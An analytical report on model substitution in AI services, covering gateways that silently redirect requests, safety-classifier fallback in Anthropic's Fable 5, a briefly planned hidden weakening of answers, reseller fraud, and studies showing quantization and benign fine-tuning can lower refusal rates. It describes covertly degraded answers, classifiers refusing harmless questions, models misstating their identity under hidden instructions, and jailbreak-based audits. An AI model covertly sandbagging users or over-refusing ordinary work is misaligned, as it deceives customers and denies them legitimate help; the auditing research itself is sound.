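# Can Non-Discrimination and Routing-Disclosure Duties Reveal Which AI Model Answered a Request?

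## How a request reaches a model, and what access law asks of a facility

Model substitution is the practice of answering a request to an AI service with a system other than the one the customer named or had reason to expect. It is possible because most customers never have a copy of the model they pay for. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and runs on a company's own computers. Customers use it through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text and the name of a model, and the service returns text and charges by the token, the word fragment in which such models read and write.

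Railways, telephone lines and power grids have long posed a related problem, because one firm may own something its competitors have to use. The law can require such a firm to give others access, treat them alike and disclose how it handles them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposed extending similar duties to large AI providers out of concern for competition between firms. Whether these duties would also expose a substituted model depends on where along its route a request can change.

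### The path of a request

Suppose a small company sells an app that answers laboratory technicians' questions, and a technician asks about storing a toxin sample. The app adds its own instructions to the question, chooses settings such as the temperature (how random the wording is), specifies which model should answer, and sends the request. The technician sees none of this, and the screen would look the same if the company switched to a cheaper model.

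The company buys from a reseller, a firm that passes requests on under the developer's model names. Many resellers run a gateway, a server that offers models from several developers through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden changes a gateway can make. The gateway can send the request to a cheaper model, cut the answer short or overstate the tokens on the bill. It can also drop part of the earlier conversation. The app has to resend that conversation at every turn because most models keep no memory between requests. If the dropped part included the app's instructions, the model answers without them.

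Swapping the model at this point takes no special skill. Claude Code Hub's *Model redirect* documents a function that rewrites the model name before the request is forwarded, while the client "remains completely unaware". The relay software New API gives its operator separate variables for the requested model and the model after redirection, so the operator can see both names while the customer sees only one.

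The request next reaches the developer's interface, which matches the model name to a particular version. Some names always refer to the same version, while others are aliases that the developer can reassign. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026, without customers having to change their code. An alias can also resolve differently for different customers at the same time. OpenAI states in *Cybersecurity checks* that what an alias resolves to depends on the access it has approved for the customer.

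A safety classifier may then examine the request. This separate program looks for dangerous content and can block or redirect what it finds. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs classifiers on its Fable models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attachment can trigger a block even if the technician's question is harmless. Since November 13, 2026, DeepSeek's API has offered its review of inputs and outputs as a parameter that developers may switch on, so the same model name can come with or without the check.

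A request may also pass through a router, software that decides which model, host or tool handles it. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, surveyed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving systems as of April 29, 2026. Amazon's router predicts how well each model in a family would answer, weighs that against cost and returns the name of the model it used. Microsoft's router has modes for cost, quality and a balance of the two, but Schmalbach found no documented record of the route for each answer. No platform in the survey offered a complete record of the route. OpenRouter, a large gateway, picks a host for each request by comparing what a good response would cost at each one.

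The choice of host matters even when the model's name stays the same. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared pairs of hosts offering the same model and found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They traced the differences to numerical precision and the low-level code that runs the model.

Finally, the model writes its answer, and an output filter may read the text as it is generated and can stop it partway. If the customer has set up a second model to take over, that model continues a streamed response from the partial text, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The start of the message still identifies the first model, and a later marker identifies the second. An app that logs only the start will record the wrong model, even though nobody has hidden anything. The answer then goes back through the reseller, who can shorten it or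 change the model name again.

### Why the name on the answer proves little

The server that sends a response writes the model name in it as ordinary text. Nothing ties that text to the weights that ran, so a reseller that has redirected a request to another model can still label the answer with the requested name. A longer version string with a date is more specific, but it is no stronger as evidence because it comes from the same server.

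Asking the model what it is does not help much either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models other than LLaMA a hidden instruction saying they were LLaMA, an assistant from Meta, and then asked them what they were. The instruction generally worked, though some models occasionally contradicted it. Without the instruction, models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

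An accurate model name also leaves out many details. Schmalbach points out that two requests under one label can differ in version, computing effort, region, use of web search and fallback (passing a request to another model because the first is blocked, overloaded or unavailable). Hidden instructions alone can make a large difference. *AgentProv* (2026), a study of how to audit these services, found that a provider's own instructions caused text-based tests to flag honest providers for substituting the model.

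### The served system and the kinds of substitution

For these reasons, the comparison should cover the served system, meaning everything that shapes an answer: the weights, hidden instructions, safety classifiers, filters, settings and the computers that run them. On this definition, a provider that switches off a classifier the customer had reason to expect has substituted the model, even though the weights are the same. Some auditors define substitution more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, exclude changes of temperature or reasoning effort because they bring a gateway no extra profit when customers pay by the token. That definition is sensible for detecting overcharging but too narrow for checking safeguards.

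The wide definition risks treating differences between honest providers as substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), another study of auditing methods, starts from the observation that such providers do not all serve a model in one standard way. The test therefore has to be what the customer named or could reasonably expect, which often depends on what the provider has said in public.

A substitution is silent when nobody tells the customer about it as it happens. It is announced when it is disclosed in the response or in a published notice that covers the date. Disclosure in the response is better because the changed model name stays in the developer's own logs, while a developer who never reads the provider's website will miss a published notice.

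Substitution can also be selective, affecting some customers or requests but not comparable ones, or uniform, affecting all customers alike, including the provider's own products. The classification depends heavily on which customers or requests count as comparable. OpenAI's cybersecurity aliases give different models to different customers, but the company could argue that a vetted security team and an anonymous account are not comparable. Substitution is uniform when a classifier diverts every flagged request to the same second model, because flagged and harmless requests are not comparable.

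Partial substitution blurs the line. Zhang and colleagues write the answers a customer receives as a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the pattern of answers from the genuine model, R the pattern from the substitute and ε the share of requests that go to the substitute. At ε = 0 the service is honest, and at ε = 1 the substitute answers everything. At ε = 0.1 it answers one request in ten, and no single response gives this away. A provider that diverts a random tenth of everybody's traffic treats individual requests differently while treating every customer the same.

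### Why providers and resellers substitute

The most obvious motive for substituting a model is to save money. A large model needs more computing power than a small one. A provider can answer some requests with an older release or a smaller model from the same family and still bill for the advertised model. Cai and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with 405 billion weights being replaced by one with 70 billion.

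Quantization is a less obvious way to save money. The provider stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so the model uses less memory and often runs faster. This changes the weights slightly, but the model keeps the same name. It counts as substitution if the host lets customers assume full precision, but not if the host states the precision it uses.

A provider can produce the same result without meaning to deceive, by moving requests from an overloaded model to a less busy one. Anthropic returns an error to API customers when the requested model is overloaded, rather than switching models. According to Schmalbach, OpenRouter's fallback can pass a request to another provider when the first is down, has reached its limit, or refuses the request on content moderation grounds. Moderation differs from an outage because the first provider has deliberately refused the request.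 After a fallback, OpenRouter charges for the model that answered and returns its name.

A safety fallback is a switch to another model that the developer intends as a safeguard. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 5 may answer instead if the subject is biology or chemistry, and Opus 4.8 may answer if it is offensive cybersecurity. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off. API customers get a refusal unless they have opted in to fallback. When a request needs extra safety checks, OpenAI in some cases lets the user retry it on a faster and possibly less capable model.

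Companies also differ in how they handle requests for retired models. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* announced that requests to a list of older models, including grok-3, would go to newer ones, mostly to grok-4.3 and at grok-4.3's price. Databricks, an intermediary, provides for a similar redirect from Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash in its *retired models policy*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring urgent safety or compliance reasons, after which the old model is no longer accessible. A redirect keeps an unmaintained app running, but on a model its owner never tested. A shutdown breaks the app, which alerts the owner to the change.

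The remaining motive is fraud, in which a reseller sells access to a well-known model but delivers a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (points of access to a named model) at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. The researchers stress that this does not establish what the operators intended. A customer is even less able to judge intent, because an answer from the wrong model looks the same whether the cause was fraud, a traffic spike or a mistake in a settings file.

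### Essential facilities and the three duties

An essential facility is an input that a dominant firm controls and that its rivals need but cannot reasonably duplicate or replace. The concern is greatest when the owner competes with the firms that depend on it. For example, a company might own the only broadband cable into a mountain town, sell internet service to households under its own brand, and rent lines to a rival that also sells to households. Laying a second cable would cost more than it could ever earn back from the town.

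The law may put three duties on the cable's owner. An access duty requires it to rent lines to the rival. A non-discrimination duty requires it to treat like customers alike, and in its stricter form, to give the rival lines as fast and repairs as prompt as those its own retail business gets. A transparency duty requires it to disclose either its terms, such as prices and technical conditions, or its handling of actual orders, such as the speed each line delivered and how long each repair took. Only the records of actual orders are evidence of whether the rival received the service set out in the terms.

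Lawyers often summarize the standard for access terms as FRAND, short for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. Requiring fair and reasonable terms prevents the owner from nominally granting access at a price no rival could pay. The non-discrimination requirement makes equal treatment part of the contract.

Suppose the rival orders fast lines and the owner quietly delivers slower ones. The owner has still given access. Comparing the rival's lines with those of the owner's own customers will show a gap, unless the owner has slowed every line in town. The published price list won't show the change. A log of delivered speeds would, provided that the duty covers speed and the owner fills in the log truthfully.

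When the facility is a model rather than a cable, the question is which of these duties, if any, would reveal that a different model had answered. Requests may also pass through a reseller, and if the reseller switches the model, a duty that binds only the developer would not apply to the reseller.

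## How a request comes to be answered by another model

The best-documented case of model substitution is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic visibly routed some requests to an older model and planned to give weakened answers to others without notice. OpenAI and DeepSeek have also answered requests with models other than the one the customer chose. Resellers seldom describe such practices, so the evidence about resellers comes from outside tests.

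### The visible fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with additional safety classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both products, reports the company's tests of the new model, and describes its safeguards.

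In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model) to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It promised to inform users whenever this happened. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback.

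The classifiers caught many harmless requests, as Anthropic had expected. It had earlier blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it made most biology and chemistry requests fall back to another model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

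Customers learned different things about a fallback depending on the product. The apps notified them of each switch, while the API refused the request unless the developer had opted in to fallback. In some other interfaces, fallback was automatic and customers could not turn it off, but the software recorded each switch as an event in the session. A program can easily miss the API's refusal because, according to Anthropic, it arrives with the status code that normally means success, an empty answer and the name claude-fable-5. The program has to read a separate field to learn why there is no answer.

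### The hidden measure

A fourth safeguard worked differently, and the launch announcement did not list it among the new classifiers. Anthropic described it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, as does Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

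The measure applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model".

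Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal state while it runs, which push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

The passage did not specify which of these Anthropic used. The revised system card describes the measure as a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

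Every weakened answer would therefore have carried the name claude-fable-5. With prompt modification or steering vectors, the weights would also have been Fable 5's, so a check of the model's name or weights could have found nothing wrong. Weakening the answers is still model substitution, because a customer who chose Fable 5 had reason to expect its full ability.

It is harder to say whether the measure was secret. Anthropic had published the policy on the first day, so anyone who read page 13 knew that some answers would be weaker, but no customer could tell which ones. An engineer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not know whether Fable 5 could do no better or Anthropic had limited it.

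Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Because so few organizations sent that traffic, the measure could have affected them seriously. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of the traffic, it would have affected about 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since organizations that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

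Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing this ban by technical means would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

Press accounts have contradicted the original passage on two points. Anthropic listed distillation with cybersecurity and biology among the safeguards that users would see, but some accounts treat the hidden measure as a defense against distillation. The confusion is understandable because both measures were aimed at competitors. A distiller copies Claude through its answers, whereas the hidden measure concerned people who wanted engineering help with their own models. The passage also ruled out sending flagged requests to a different model,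 and critics learned of the measure by reading about it in the system card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model.

That second error matters to anyone who hopes users will catch hidden substitutions themselves. The outcry that began within hours of the release was about a paragraph. Without that paragraph, someone would have had to notice that Fable 5 did worse than it should on a narrow set of engineering questions, and then rule out the ordinary explanation that the questions were hard.

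Lambert objected mainly to the concealment. He wrote that the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating but were within Anthropic's rights, and asked why it had not built a similar classifier for AI research. Others objected on competition grounds. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

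### The reversal and the rules in force

Late on June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic reversed its policy of hiding the safeguard and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's longer statement to developers. It said that, starting that week, flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

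On June 11, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of revisions at the front. The card now describes a classifier that triggers fallback to an Opus model. Readers can still learn from the card that an earlier version of the safeguard existed, but they need Willison's or Lambert's quotation to see what Anthropic first told its customers.

The fallback rules kept changing after that. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

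Fable 5 performed worse after its return in at least one outside test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returned model solved 54.8% of the tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, on the first attempt, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor identified the new classifier as the biggest change. Fable 5 had kept its name but lost roughly half of its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%.

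Anthropic later revised the biology classifier, on August 6, in its own apps and on its own platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until those versions were updated, the same question sent to "Fable 5" could also go through different filters depending on the provider. Even after the revision, the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

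Anthropic has since extended fallback to newer Opus models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out. The rules for its apps now differ by model and subject:

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
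| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

"Dual-use" here covers subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. In frontier model development, the Fable classifiers still cover distributed training, chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips.

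After a flagged message triggers a switch, the app stays on the replacement model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Changing it back may trigger another switch, because the classifier still reads the flagged message. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

When Opus answers in place of Fable 5, Anthropic charges Opus's rates. It also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any answer begins, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says it bills for the first three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false alarms.

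The rules for the Opus models may also treat customers differently. Anthropic says its work on the classifiers includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". If those signals affect when a classifier triggers, two customers could send identical requests and get answers from different models.

### What fallback did to test scores

Organizations that test AI models had to decide whether to count answers from a fallback model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, let Opus 4.8 answer whatever the classifiers flagged. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and in 9% of the questions in one of those tests, Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 came first on the index with 64.9. Anthropic's lower fallback figure of less than 5% is consistent with these results, since Anthropic counted sessions across all its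 users, while Artificial Analysis counted tasks in tests with many science questions, which accounted for most of the fallbacks.

The effect was far larger in some subjects. Vals AI reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the model refused many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity, so it also ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compared the fallback results with scores in which Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback answers, scoring 93.18%, and 94th without them, scoring 55.56%.

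These two scores make it possible to estimate how much of the test Opus 4.8 took. Let *a* be the share of all questions that Fable 5 itself answered correctly, *f* the share that went to Opus 4.8, and *q* the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on that share. If both scores come from the same set of answers, then

a + fq = 93.18%, and a = 55.56%.

Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to 37.62% of all the questions, so it must have received at least that many. It cannot have received more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. So Opus 4.8 wrote between 38% and 44% of the answers behind a score published under Fable 5's name. At least 89% of Fable 5's own answers were correct, so the lower score does not mean that it was bad at science.

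An average score can hide the effect of fallback. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. A law firm choosing a model by that index would lose little by ignoring fallback, but a biology laboratory doing the same would be badly misled about which model it would be using.

The scores above do not show how Fable 5 would have done on the questions it never answered. The system card has a better comparison, because Anthropic ran the same weights with and without the public safeguards on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 with fallback scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%. A classifier intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5 therefore led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points,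 while Fable 5 led it by 1.6. Fallback seems to have removed most of the advantage on this test, though the exact loss is uncertain because scores vary somewhat from run to run.

On long tasks, the model can also change partway through. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 on about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. This difference is weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result because the two rates come from different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder.

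Fallback was still common enough to matter in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its index. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 drops from 85.02% to 79.03% if tasks completed with help from a fallback model count as failures. There were 23 such tasks out of 267, and the drop implies that 16 of them had passed.

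It is not clear which score a tester should publish. The Batch pointed out that a score taken without the classifiers is for a product the public cannot buy, while a score taken with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Mercor measured a 10-point drop of this kind in July. The score with fallback is probably more useful to someone choosing a model, if it comes with the fallback rate for their kind of work.

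### OpenAI's and DeepSeek's switches

OpenAI was already switching models over cybersecurity concerns before Anthropic launched Fable 5. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it considered capable enough at hacking to need extra precautions. When automated checks detected suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, an earlier and more general model. The company acknowledged that legitimate security work could set off the checks. Affected customers could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through a program for verified users.

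OpenAI described the rerouting in its developer documentation and added an on-screen notice later. The notice appeared first in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, with other versions to follow. In the meantime, a programmer could select GPT-5.3-Codex and get code from GPT-5.2 without being notified. Someone who found the code disappointing might reasonably have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex.

An earlier switch in ChatGPT was instead meant to improve the response. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI expected it to respond better to a person in distress.

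Late that month, many subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that some of them valued for its warmth, complained that ChatGPT was moving them to another model in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that the system chose a model for each message, that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In early October, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead.

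OpenAI had announced the practice weeks before the complaints. But users could not learn from the announcement which messages it applied to, and the offer to name the model on request helped only people who already suspected a switch. The offer also depended on OpenAI supplying ChatGPT with the right answer, since language models are unreliable at identifying their own version. The subscribers noticed because the tone changed, and they might have taken much longer to notice a switch between two models with similar tones.

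In September 2026, DeepSeek redirected requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. The names are conflicting clues to quality, because 4.1 is the later version but Flash is the lighter line. A developer would have to test the replacement on their own work to find out whether it was better or worse. A redirect that depends only on the requested name needs no classifier. It sends every request for that name to the new model, including harmless ones, and rewording a request makes no difference.

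### Resellers that deliver something else

The 24 endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested in *Real Money, Fake Models* belonged to "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Customers include people who don't buy directly from the developers because of price, payment requirements or regional restrictions. The researchers, based at the German cybersecurity center CISPA, searched academic work and identified 17 of these services, which 187 papers had used. They chose three for detailed testing.

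The researchers sent the same test questions to the developer's own API and to the shadow API that offered the model under the same name. The scores should have been close if both served the same system, but they differed by as much as 47.21 percentage points. On a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. The shadow APIs' safety behavior also differed unpredictably from the originals'.

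A gap in scores is only indirect evidence of another model, because a reseller that cuts answers short or drops part of the prompt could also lower the score while using the genuine weights. The researchers therefore added identity checks, which compare the pattern of an endpoint's answers with the patterns of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed. These checks are more direct, but they still rely on the model's answers rather than an inspection of its weights.

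The 45.83% comes from three services that the researchers selected, so it should not be taken as the failure rate of resellers in general. It counts endpoints rather than requests, so a rarely used endpoint weighs as much as a popular one. It also does not show whether the other 14 services were honest. In the 187 papers, a result published as a measurement of GPT-5 may describe some other model, and if the authors kept only the name that the service returned, they have no record of which model answered.

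## Whether the replacement has weaker safeguards

A replacement model can be less capable than the named one, meaning it solves fewer problems correctly, or less safeguarded, meaning it gives harmful help more readily. Researchers usually measure safeguards by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system declines to answer. Customers may notice poor work from a less capable model, but they probably won't notice weaker safeguards, because ordinary requests rarely trigger safeguards.

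### Capability and safeguards in the known cases

When Claude Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, the replacement is less capable and has weaker safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had tested how several models handled harmful cybersecurity requests and had found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust, ahead of Opus 4.8's. A request that Fable 5's classifiers block therefore goes to a model that is easier to misuse. This makes sense if the danger lies in Fable 5's extra ability, which is how Anthropic explained the new classifiers. A model with weaker safeguards is not necessarily more dangerous, since the danger also depends on what the model can do once it complies.

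None of the companies' other switches clearly involves weaker safeguards. The measure that Anthropic first planned to hide in Fable 5 would have made the model worse at one kind of engineering without making it more likely to give harmful help. OpenAI expected the reasoning model that took over sensitive ChatGPT conversations to respond better to people in distress. Its switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 gave users a model less capable at hacking, but that alone doesn't show which model refused more often.

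Zhang and colleagues measured both properties in their audit of three unofficial resellers. For safety, they sent two standard sets of harmful requests, using four known methods of getting around refusals, and a judge model scored how harmful each answer was. The results were mixed. Under one method, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller, double the 0.02 it scored through OpenAI's own API, but both scores are close to zero. Under another method, the same reseller scored lower than OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through all three resellers than through Google. The gap was widest when the resellers scored about 0.67 and Google scored 0.90.

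The Gemini result is weak evidence of better safeguards. The same resellers' versions also did far worse than Google's on medical exam questions, and whatever lowered the quality of those answers may have lowered the quality of the harmful ones too. The judge checked whether an answer was valid as well as harmful, so a failed attempt to give harmful help could score as low as a refusal.

The choice of measure also matters in tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training on new examples. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured both how often such models complied with harmful requests and how often their answers were harmful. The compliance rate was generally higher, because a model can comply with a harmful request but give a harmless answer. In the smallest Llama model, one rate often rose while the other fell.

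Laboratory tests show more clearly that a model's safeguards can weaken without a loss of capability. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight by two methods. Its text quality score rose by about 8 points with both methods, while its refusal rate fell by 62 points with one and 68 with the other. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, another small model, both measures fell.

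| | Safeguards as strong or stronger | Safeguards weaker |
|---|---|---|
| **As capable or more** | ChatGPT's switch to a reasoning model for users in distress (as OpenAI expected) | Llama 3.2 1B after 4-bit compression (laboratory) |
| **Less capable** | Fable 5's hidden weakening; possibly Gemini 2.5 Flash from resellers | Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8; Qwen 2.5 1.5B after 4-bit compression (laboratory) |

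The top right cell is the most troubling for a customer because checking the model's ordinary work would find nothing wrong. The cell's only entry comes from a laboratory.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Kadadekar's full audit covered 51 combinations of model and compression format, built from six models. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, the two 4-bit methods. In the formats with about 5 bits or more per weight, the refusal rate, as measured by the judge model, changed by less than three points.

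These results may not hold for large commercial models, since the biggest model in the audit had about 7 billion weights. The quality scores also measured only how coherent the text was and how closely it matched a reference answer, so a compressed model could keep its score and still get worse at hard problems.

Other audits have found that compression sometimes makes models refuse more. Kaya (2026) investigated why in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, which tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, at full precision and with 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen 2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya wrote the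 start of a compliant reply for it, the original went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit version in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change.

Compression rounds each weight, so it replaces the original weights W with W + E, where E is the rounding error. To find out whether the size of the error or its pattern mattered, Kaya built models with weights

W + aE

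for several values of a. At a = 1 this is the ordinary compressed model, at a = 2 the error is twice as large, and at a = −1 it has the same size but the opposite sign. In both models that had changed, the effect grew roughly in proportion to a. At a = −1 it pointed the other way, although neither reversed result was significant by itself. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The changes in refusal therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, and a different 4-bit format made with other software changed neither model significantly.

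Even if a host truthfully states its precision, that alone doesn't tell a customer how readily the model refuses, because two "4-bit" versions of the same model can differ. Someone has to compare each version with the original. The standard quality check may miss such differences. With half the real rounding error applied, Llama 3.2 3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, while its score on that check barely changed.

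At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant change in any model's overall rate. In one of the tests, the verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly canceled out. So if a customer sees a model answer a request that it refused last week, that is very little evidence that its safeguards are weaker.

Switching to a different model can change refusal rates more than compressing the original. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five open models on harmful medical requests. At full precision, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than any change caused by compression. Meditron-7B, a medical model that had not been trained to follow instructions, had the lowest rate, so expertise in a subject evidently does not make a model refuse harmful requests about it.

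A host can also serve a fine-tuned version under the original name. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, count this among the substitutions that can compromise safety. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics caused a substantial loss of safety, though less than training on harmful material did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar effect from training on a general set of instructions and answers. The harmfulness scores of three open models rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30, even with no attempt to get around their refusals.

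According to *DataShield* (2026), after harmless fine-tuning, models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally but are more inclined to comply. A host could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's refusals while improving it for accountants or programmers. Its customers would see better work under the same name. These experiments show that this could happen, but none examined a model that a commercial host was selling.

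### Safeguards outside the weights

A host can weaken a system's safeguards without changing its weights. Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Mythos 5, and its extra protection comes from classifiers. If someone ran the weights without those classifiers and called the result Fable 5, a check of the weights would not reveal that the classifiers were missing.

Anthropic itself planned to use the name "Fable 5" for two different levels of protection. Its launch announcement described a program that would give selected researchers access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left in place. This would not be deceptive, since the researchers would know what they were getting, but someone who read their results would need to know which level applied.

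Hidden instructions can also contain safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model, and was still working on a training fix for future releases. A developer who builds a counseling service on the API gets the same weights without these instructions, and so lacks the safeguard unless they write similar ones.

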